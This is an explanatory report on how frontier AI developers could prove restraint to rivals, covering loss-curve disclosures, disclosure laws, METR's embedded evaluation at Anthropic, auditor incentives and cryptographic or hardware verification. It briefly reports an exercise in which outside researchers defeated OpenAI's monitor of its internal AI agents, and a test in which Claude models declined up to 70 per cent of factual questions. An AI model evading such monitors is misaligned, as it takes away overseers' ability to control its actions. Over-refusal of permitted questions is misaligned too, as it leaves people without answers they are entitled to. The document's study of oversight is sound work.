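METR analysed the figures within days. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) plots the loss of 13 models that OpenAI had tested on the same sample of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If the losses are in natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave the correct next token was rising by about 2 per cent a year before February 2026 and 17 per cent a year after that.

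People disagree about what caused the break. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research all at once. On that reading, the steep line mostly shows OpenAI catching up and may not last. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape may come from the way OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI concedes that its test sample is small. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement because the test text is OpenAI's private code. So even after a disclosure that put the company at some disadvantage, readers still disagree about whether it has sped up for good.

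Loss would also have badly misled a rival that relied on it alone to judge OpenAI's pace before 2026. Mowshowitz observes on thezvi that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have much the same loss. Yet reinforcement learning was making OpenAI's models far more capable in those years.

Anthropic answered on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published the company's loss curve and argued that loss alone would make a poor limit. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that outsiders can compare only the shapes of the two curves, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese-language report, gives the figures behind Kaplan's main objection. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability.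 GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first.

Kaplan also objects that companies under such a limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. He adds that they could very easily make their loss look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z could be excellent at nearly everything, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives that text a probability of zero. Larsen, Lifland and Westover expect people to notice tricks this crude. To catch subtler ones, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring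 out abilities the company had hidden.

Larsen and colleagues still think a loss limit would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party enforced it. Their larger worry is that researchers would keep discovering better methods without using them. A company that had kept to the limit for a year might then break it and catch up very quickly. This matters more to a rival than minor cheating, because the published loss would look equally reassuring however many unused methods the company had accumulated.

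### What the law makes companies disclose

Three laws require frontier developers to disclose facts about their models, and each divides those facts between the public and an authority.

| Law | What the public sees | What only an authority sees |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety framework, and a transparency report with each new frontier model | Reports of safety incidents, summaries of risks from internal use |
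| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Safety framework | Reports of safety incidents |
| The EU's AI Act | Summary of training data | Training compute and other technical documentation |

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting any reinforcement learning, and puts its heaviest duties on large developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and says how far outside evaluators took part. The report need not give the model's training compute, though readers can infer that it exceeded the threshold. A developer that uses a model only in-house doesn't have to publish a transparency report on it. It must send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services,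 normally every three months, but rivals don't see them.

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The law could still help a developer convince rivals of its restraint. It requires the developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework that covers risks from internal use. If Anthropic wrote its 14-day limit into that framework, breaking the limit could bring a penalty of up to $1 million, far less than a frontier developer might gain from a breach. More usefully, a developer that changes its framework in any important way must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Rivals would soon learn if the company dropped the limit, though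 they still couldn't tell whether it had kept to the limit until then.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment review of the law, describe its design as trusting companies to manage their own risks and disclose the evidence, while government bodies get the power to verify what they claim. The review calls SB 53 a critical first step. It finds that California still needs to strengthen the supply of people who can evaluate models, make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and respond to the prospect of recursive self-improvement. A pacing promise would depend heavily on the first and last of these. (One of the review's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.)

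New York's law follows the same model but requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California usually gives them 15 days. Faster reports are valuable, but they wouldn't reveal a secret training run that goes well.

European rules come closest to requiring the information a rival would want. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. The developer must also record the training compute and give the figure on request to the Commission's AI Office, where officials must protect confidential information. This resembles the arrangement in which an independent body sees the records and tells rivals only its conclusion, except that the AI Office has no duty to tell rivals whether a developer is holding back. The duties apply to models that a company places on the European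 market, so they may not cover a model it keeps to itself.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much cleverer than themselves. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. This committed the company to restraint as well as research, since it couldn't use the team's chips to build products.

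The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Fortune later reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed sources, that the team had never received close to 20 per cent and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

Outsiders could never have checked the pledge, because they knew neither how much compute OpenAI had secured nor how much the team used. They also couldn't have said what would count as keeping it. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute a year in 2023, and its supply then tripled every year. If the pledge meant 20 units every year, the team's share would have started at 20 per cent. If it meant 20 units in total, spread evenly over four years, the team would have received 5 per cent of the company's compute in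 the first year and 0.2 per cent in the fourth. According to Fortune's sources, the company never made clear how it would calculate the team's share.

Outsiders could have held the company to its promise if the promise had specified a quantity, such as 40 million chip-hours by July 2027, and someone to count it each year. Lifland and colleagues' proposal to reserve 25 per cent of compute for safety work depends on auditors inside the company because someone has to do the counting. The public learned about the shortfall only because people resigned and talked to reporters, and it has never seen the accounts.

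### When silence is evidence

Readers can sometimes learn from what companies choose not to publish. Suppose five developers each promised to wait before using a new model for research, and they waited 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 days. Each can prove its figure without expense or effort, and none can fake one. If all of them stay silent, rivals can only assume that each waited the average, 10 days, so the two that waited longer gain by publishing. Once they do, the average among the silent developers falls to 5 days, and the developer that waited 10 publishes too. That lowers the average to 2.5 days, which gives the developer that waited 5 a reason to publish. Only the developer that didn't wait stays silent, so rivals can infer that its figure is 0.

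The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument, which others call unravelling, in 1981 about sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods. By this argument, an honest developer has a strong reason to publish, and rivals have a reason to treat an unexplained silence as bad news.

This holds, however, only if publishing does a developer no harm. Suppose it hurts each developer as much as losing 6 days' credit, perhaps because the records also reveal when its next model will be ready. The developers that waited 15 and 20 days still publish. The one that waited 10 days would net 4 days' credit by publishing, but rivals credit it with 5 if it stays silent, so it doesn't publish, and neither do the two that waited less. A rival that assumes the worst of every silent developer will therefore be unfair to the one that waited 10 days.

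The argument also fails if companies can invent their figures, since all five would then claim 20 days. SB 53's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk helps a little. Another requirement is that everyone agrees on which figures are good news. They would agree about waiting times, but a developer may want investors to think it used an enormous amount of compute and rivals to think it used very little. Saying nothing suits the developer whether the true figure is high or low, so readers can't infer much from a missing compute figure.

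Readers may also fail to draw the inference when they should. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In each round of their experiment, one player saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal or withhold it, but couldn't lie. The other player then guessed the number. Guessers earned more for accurate guesses, while the players who knew the number earned more for high ones. In theory, only a 1 should stay hidden for long, but players often hid low numbers and revealed high ones. Many guessers weren't suspicious enough, so players earned more by hiding low numbers. Guessers did better when they learned the true number after every round. People who read AI companies' reports seldom learn what was left out, though they did in the case of the 20 per cent pledge and a few others.

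The exchange over loss went more as Grossman and Milgrom would predict. When OpenAI published its record, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked the company and said it had done more than Anthropic. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to follow, and asked Anthropic to explain its reasons if it thought the measure was poor. Anthropic published its curve and its objections twelve days after OpenAI. Its silence had become awkward only because a competitor had published and well-informed people were watching for a reply.

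A developer can make missing disclosures easier to notice by announcing a publication schedule. If it commits to publishing the same figures on the first of every month, anyone can see on the second whether they are missing. Google had publicly committed to releasing reports on its models, and British lawmakers asked why the Gemini 2.5 report was late, according to Stanford HAI.

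## What evaluators inside a company can and cannot vouch for

A company chooses every figure in its transparency reports, but an embedded evaluator can examine the records behind those figures and ask about any the company left out. Amodei wanted evaluators to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models and how the finished models behave. The fullest test of this idea so far is METR's work at Anthropic in the second half of 2026. METR was measuring how fast the company was moving, not whether it was holding back, but the terms of the work show what a rival could learn from an evaluator in that position.

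### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked from 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay, to 29 October. Anthropic announced employee-like access only on 15 October, so most of the work took place under an earlier arrangement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, which over that period comes to roughly half a year of one person's work. It also reports that the team held about fifteen interviews with staff.

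*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what its evaluators saw, which includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used in each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline any request. METR did not ask for or receive a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

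METR's main public evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch AI capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the 19 months before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score, but not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index, which are some of the largest sources of doubt. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR got 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

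Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October, though Anthropic's staff had no consensus on that share. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

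### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a note that Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted information. It could also share its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them.

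Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors speed up. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld items included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden.

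The missing evidence matters because the public benchmark analysis alone can't rule out a speed-up of 10 per cent or a near tripling. METR had seen more, which helped it settle on a speed-up of about two times, but outsiders can't check whether it weighed the unpublished evidence correctly. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal" (quoted by Brinsa). Full disclosure might not have settled the question either, because METR and Anthropic's researchers were both quite unsure how to interpret much of the redacted material.

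Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to speed up. This is a respectable reason, since a company that wants the industry to slow down shouldn't publish its best methods for going faster. But a company could give the same reason for removing merely embarrassing details, and only the evaluator would know the difference.

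An evaluator can report whether a company's redactions cover trade secrets or bad news without revealing the secrets. When METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work, it judged the redactions justified on balance. Brinsa notes that in November 2026 METR recorded Anthropic's reasoning without endorsing it. If METR gave a verdict on the redactions in every report, and Anthropic agreed never to remove that verdict, a rival would know which kind of information had been redacted.

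Evaluators also benefit from the right to disclose that something is missing from a report. Without it, a report could look complete even after its most awkward findings had been removed. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, it drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR then approved the final version. Readers can't tell from that summary what the first draft contained. In November, METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, and readers could see roughly where the gaps were.

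Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but thought them acceptable if that was what it took to get the report at all. He also endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give the full evidence to people with the power to act on it, though rivals still shouldn't see it.

### What a rival can infer

METR's most useful finding about whether Anthropic's statements can be trusted came from comparing the public and private versions of one risk report. In the public version, released in August, Brinsa recounts, Anthropic stated that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied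 an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the models were to that threshold. An evaluator who can read both the public and non-public versions of a report is well placed to vouch for a company's candour. If Anthropic announced that it had kept its new model out of capabilities research for 14 days, a similar team could compare the announcement with the company's records.

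A rival learns very little about restraint itself from the November report. The assessment ended before Anthropic announced the 14-day limit. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, which is close to what a rival would want to know, but Anthropic dropped that check midway. METR had reached no conclusion by then, so the decision doesn't show that the split was bad. The decision is still awkward because Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* names compute allocation as one of three measurements the public needs, and promises that embedded evaluators will monitor such figures.

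So competitors learned that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace. They also learned that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) summarises it in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. In a close race, such news may make others hurry. Competitors didn't learn whether Anthropic was giving anything up. If the only purpose were to reassure rivals, publishing the compute split and keeping the speed private would have been better. But the same report also has to serve voters and legislators, who have good reasons to want to know the speed.

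The width of METR's estimate also limits what a developer can usefully promise. Suppose Anthropic had promised to improve its models no faster than it did before October 2025. Because the estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, an evaluator with access to its internal scores could hardly tell a small breach from a very large one. An evaluator can check a promise about dates, chips or permitted uses much more precisely.

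In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Outsiders therefore need to see the evidence and argue about it, she says, because an evaluator's private verdict can't set a standard for anyone else. Her argument is strong against a bare verdict that a model is safe, but weaker against a verdict that a company waited 14 days, because people who agree on the rule can mostly agree on what would break it.

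#### Checking a 14-day wait from inside

Suppose that during the 14 days, Anthropic's staff and their AI agents give the new model 100,000 jobs, and that 1 in 100 is forbidden research. An evaluator who picks 300 jobs at random from the log has a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one forbidden job:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

Checking 300 jobs at 20 minutes each takes 100 hours, or about two working days for a team of six. If only 1 job in 1,000 is forbidden, the chance of finding at least one falls to 26 per cent. Getting it back to 95 per cent would mean checking about 3,000 jobs, which would take the same team 1,000 hours, or about four weeks.

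A few evaluators can therefore catch widespread cheating, but they might miss a handful of experiments, which may be enough to find a better training method. They also have to recognise a forbidden job when they see one. The hardest problem is that sampling a log can't reveal jobs the company left out of it.

A developer's right to decline an evaluator's requests creates the same difficulty on a larger scale. In the assurance game, a rival that starts out 60 per cent sure that a developer is complying needs an evaluator who would clear a cheat no more than 21 per cent of the time. If a breach were equally likely to be anywhere in the company, an honest and competent evaluator would have to see at least 79 per cent of the places where it might be. But a developer that meant to cheat would put the forbidden work in the part it planned not to show. An evaluator who sees 95 per cent of a company,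 selected by the company itself, may therefore give a suspicious rival less assurance than one who sees 80 per cent selected at random. At a minimum, the evaluator should be free to publish a list of the requests the developer refused.

Evaluations can also take too long. METR published a week after an eleven-week study ended, but a rival deciding whether to match a 14-day wait needs an answer within days. A team that already knows the company's systems could answer much faster, which is a good reason to keep evaluators in place between reports.

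### Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays

The argument so far assumes that METR would publish an unwelcome finding. In an experiment in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues changed the terms on which auditors measured factories' pollution. The experiment suggests how much can go wrong when auditors have reason not to report unwelcome findings.

About half of the 473 factories kept hiring their own auditors. At the others, auditors earned a fixed fee, and independent technicians repeated about a fifth of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, those auditors also earned more if their readings matched the technicians'.

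Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). In repeat measurements, 59 per cent exceeded it. Auditors on the new terms were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a reading that was really over the limit, and the factories they visited cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the terms must explain much of the difference.

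These figures can stand in for *w*, the chance that an auditor clears a cheat. If factories' own auditors reported only 7 of every 59 breaches, they cleared about 88 per cent of offenders. A rival that was 60 per cent sure that a developer was not cheating should be only 63 per cent sure after a clean report from such an auditor. If the new terms cut that 88 per cent by four-fifths, to about 18, the same report would raise the rival's confidence to nearly 90 per cent, just enough for it to hold back. The percentages should not be taken literally, because auditing factory soot in Gujarat is very different from auditing AI research in San Francisco. But in this example, changing the auditor's terms was enough to turn a nearly useless audit into an adequate one.

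| | Gujarat, usual system | Gujarat, experiment | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | Random assignment | Anthropic |
| Who pays | The factory | A central fund | METR's donors |
| Who repeats the work | Nobody routinely | Technicians, for about a fifth of readings | Nobody with the same access |

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in funding commitments over six months of 2026, so it could operate without Anthropic's goodwill, at least financially. But the Gujarat results don't show how much changing the payment arrangement alone would achieve.

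An unpaid evaluator still depends on the company for access. METR pointed out that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. This access is most of what distinguishes its work, so the risk of losing it may influence METR much as a fee influences an auditor. Staff members' career prospects can also create conflicts of interest. One member of the November team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

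Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself from judging Anthropic under the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

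Friendship might well make an evaluator lenient, and METR's published reviews give some evidence on whether it has. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of automating research, and found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support it. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. It criticised Anthropic again in November, over how close the company was to a factor of two.

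A record like that can make an evaluator's later praise more credible to a rival. In the earlier example, a 20 per cent chance that the developer had captured its auditor limited the rival's confidence to 84 per cent after a clean report. If an honest evaluator would have published criticism like METR's half the time, and a captured one only a tenth of the time, the rival should lower its estimate of the chance of capture from 20 per cent to about 5 after reading it. A clean report would then raise its confidence to about 91 per cent.

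These criticisms did Anthropic little harm, though. METR mostly shared the company's conclusions and disputed how well it had argued for them. Anthropic may not have minded even the November headline, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and some investors would have been pleased to hear that its research was going twice as fast. A rival would want to know whether METR would publish a finding that Anthropic had broken a promise, and METR has not yet faced that test in public.

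#### More than one evaluator

Rechecking is easier to arrange than random assignment, because Anthropic has more than one evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the consulting firm Accenture, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. It also mentions early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. SecureBio's expertise is relevant to whether a model could help someone make a weapon, so it can tell a rival little about pace.

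Accenture has the staff for large audits, but it is also Anthropic's business partner. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to sell and install Claude, with training for about 30,000 Accenture employees. Under Anthropic's own criteria, independent evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm of Accenture's size may not depend on any one partner, but a team inside it might. Arthur Andersen, which sold consulting services to Enron while auditing it, is an example of how such dependence can compromise an audit.

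Anthropic could let one evaluator repeat a random fifth of another's checks, using the same records. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeating checks would work for questions with a definite answer, such as when a model finished training, but it would work badly for the size of the acceleration, where two honest teams could easily report 1.3 and 2.5.

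The October terms improve on the earlier ones. Six METR employees have company hardware and desks, and can use internal tools about as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic has no veto over publication of their risk analysis. EconoTimes adds that the company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. How much a rival can rely on the terms depends on which findings METR can publish and which Anthropic can redact. METR should be able to publish at least one sentence reporting any breach it finds of the 14-day limit, and Anthropic could easily write that into the contract.

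### What other companies have agreed to

In September, Altman promised that OpenAI would follow Anthropic's example. OpenAI had already let outsiders in for narrower work. In an exercise included in METR's list of updates for October, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents for misbehaviour. They found several new weaknesses. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI reported that it had fixed those affecting its live systems, but METR had not verified the fixes.

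That exercise gives good evidence about a safeguard as it stood in July. A rival could learn from it that OpenAI was willing to have its faults published, but not whether OpenAI had paused training in September, as its leaders later claimed. A promise of access doesn't reassure anyone about a pause that ends before the evaluators arrive. Evaluators already inside the company with access to training records could have confirmed the pause in an afternoon, while it was still going on.

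The White House Accord on Super Intelligence extended a version of the idea to all six companies that signed it, which pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord sets no penalty for breaking the pledge, makes nobody responsible for enforcing it, and lets each company decide whom to invite and what to show them. One signatory could give a team free access to its offices for a year, another could hire a consultant to review a single product for a week, and both could say they had kept the pledge. Learning only that a developer complies with the accord should therefore hardly change a rival's view of that developer.

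In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models with some of the usual safeguards relaxed and published their findings. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were too willing to help with harmful requests.

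This arrangement removes the need to trust an intermediary, because the rival does the testing itself. It also avoids most of the danger to trade secrets, since the models were already on sale. But because the rival tests only those models, it can't verify that the developer has refrained from training a model or from using one it has trained. The arrangement also depended on fragile goodwill. That same August, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing.

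Cross-testing could be more useful as a supplement to embedded evaluators. For instance, if a developer claimed to have released its best model, evaluators could compare a rival's published test results for that model with the results of the developer's internal models.

### Examiners inside banks

Bank supervision, Amodei's precedent for embedded evaluators, relies very little on publication.

Examiners from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency work for long periods inside the largest American banks. They have a legal right to the records, and the bank can't cut a finding from their reports. But the reports are confidential, so a bank may not show them to its competitors. Competitors take comfort mainly from knowing that the same agencies hold every bank to the same rules and can fine or restrict a bank that breaks them.

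A bank examiner can order a bank to change its conduct even if nobody else can read the examiner's report. Voluntary evaluators have no such power, so any assurance they provide has to come from what they publish. A right to redact their reports is therefore more damaging than it would be in banking. If METR can't tell anyone what it found, it can only try to persuade Anthropic.

Legal power hasn't made bank examiners reliable, either. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report described a culture in which supervisors deferred too readily to the banks. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had been slow to see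 how serious the problems were and hadn't done enough to make the bank fix the ones they found.

AI evaluators should worry about the case of JPMorgan Chase, which lost more than $6 billion in 2012 on trades made by its chief investment office. About 110 examiners were working inside the bank at the time, according to The New York Times, while METR has six people at Anthropic. The examiners mostly sat with the departments that regulators considered riskiest, and none was stationed in the office that made the trades.

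## Whether a developer can prove restraint without giving up its secrets

Human examiners can catch violations only where they are present, and while there they see much that the company would rather keep private. Confidentiality-preserving verification, which means checking that a developer kept a rule without learning its secrets, might reduce both problems. It usually relies on cryptography or on devices attached to the developer's computers. Researchers designed most of the methods for treaties between governments, especially the United States and China, and engineers have tried many of them only in small tests.

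### Sealing a record

The simplest tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called its fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

Suppose a developer logs every job that runs on its chips, and publishes the fingerprint of the day's log each evening. Six months later an inspector asks for the log of 3 March. If the company has since deleted a line, the file it hands over won't match the fingerprint it published. Cryptographers call this a commitment, because the company has fixed its account before showing it to anyone. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the log, provided the company mixes some random characters into the file first. (Otherwise a rival could test guesses at a short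 record, such as a single date.)

The company doesn't have to reveal the whole log either. It can fingerprint each entry, then each pair of fingerprints, and so on until one remains, which it publishes. To prove that one entry out of a million was in the log, it reveals only that entry and 20 fingerprints, which total about 640 bytes.

All of this can be done now and costs almost nothing. Scher (2026) suggests a signed ledger of this kind for AI companies' code in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. But a commitment proves only that a company hasn't changed its log since sealing it, and the log could have been false from the start.

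### Rerunning parts of a training run

A checker can test whether a log is true by repeating some of the work. Developers regularly save snapshots of a model during training, and a developer could commit to these snapshots, the code and the order of the training data. The checker would then pick a few stretches of the run at random, load the snapshot from the start of each, run the declared code on the declared data, and see whether the result matched the next snapshot. The result probably wouldn't match if the developer had trained on something else.

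Even an honest rerun rarely gives exactly the same numbers, because chips working in parallel may add figures in a different order each time and round them differently. Developers can force a fixed order, but *OVIG* (2026), a paper on auditing training, notes that this can raise costs or change how the training runs. Its method compares gradients, the adjustments calculated at each step, and accepts small differences within a range set by experiment. A wider range produces fewer false alarms but makes cheating harder to detect.

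Rerunning also exposes nearly everything, because the checker needs the code, the data and the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore proposes doing it in a data centre that every party trusts not to leak. The paper calls this "a tall order" and lists such centres among the things governments need to start on early.

With such a centre, a developer could account for its computing power by declaring every job and letting the checker rerun a sample. Researchers call this compute accounting. Suppose the developer has 100,000 chips and accounts for 95 per cent of their time over 14 days. At the chip speeds used earlier, the other 5 per cent could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the earlier training example. The developer therefore can't have hidden a run of that size on those chips during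 those 14 days.

### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors could also look for traces of a forbidden run on the chips themselves. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory, which an inspector could later compare with the runs the owner had declared.

Inspectors wouldn't need to examine many chips. If 2 per cent of them hold traces of a forbidden run and the inspectors pick 150 at random, the chance that they catch at least one is

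1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The answer is nearly the same whether the developer has 10,000 chips or a million.

This calculation assumes that the inspectors' register lists every chip. Suppose the developer owns 100,000 chips, uses 2,000 of them for the forbidden run, and leaves those off the register. The inspectors could then examine all of the other 98,000 and find nothing. If the developer leaves off only 1,000, a sample of 150 still has a 78 per cent chance of including a chip used for the run, so a developer trying to avoid detection would leave off all 2,000.

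Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards instead of hunting for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips, while a cheat could spread a training run over many small sites. Developers rent many of their chips from cloud providers, so an auditor checking a company can also compare the providers' invoices with the chip register, which should match. The auditor might still miss chips rented through a subsidiary or a friendly partner.

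### Chips that vouch for their own work

Some processors contain a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the computer's owner can't read or alter. When a program starts there, the chip computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Anyone can use the manufacturer's public key to confirm that a genuine chip started exactly that program, without learning anything about the data. For example, a developer and its rivals might agree on a program that runs finished models but can't train new ones, and a valid signature would show that a chip had loaded it.

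*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the versions built into AI chips don't yet support work spread over several chips, though Nvidia has said that a future generation will. For now they suit a limited task on one chip, such as testing a small model, but not a frontier training run on thousands. *OVIG* adds that attackers may get in through the chip's design or its host computer. Anyone who extracted the secret key could forge a signature for any program.

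For chips without such features, Scher and Thiergart describe a separate secure processor beside each AI chip, in a case that destroys the chip if anybody tampers with it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the work its owner had declared. In November 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. By mid-2026 related devices had reached the pilot stage. Amodo was building a system to intercept data and recompute results on one rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, was running a test site where a government-funded team tried to defeat the devices and published its findings, including the failures.

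### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without telling them anything more. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball that look identical to a colour-blind friend. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You then say whether he swapped them. If you couldn't tell them apart, you would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, he is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

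Proofs about computer programs also rest on random questions that only an honest prover can reliably answer. A hash function picks the questions, so the prover can put the whole exchange in one file for anyone to check later.

Anthropic released FlashProve, a system of this kind, in November 2026 and describes it in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Inference means running a model that has already been trained. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights (its parameters) and can then attach to each reply a proof that those weights produced it, while keeping the weights secret.

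Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. One chip produced the proof for a 1,024-token request in a little over nine seconds, or about 110 tokens a second. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. Each proof is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds.

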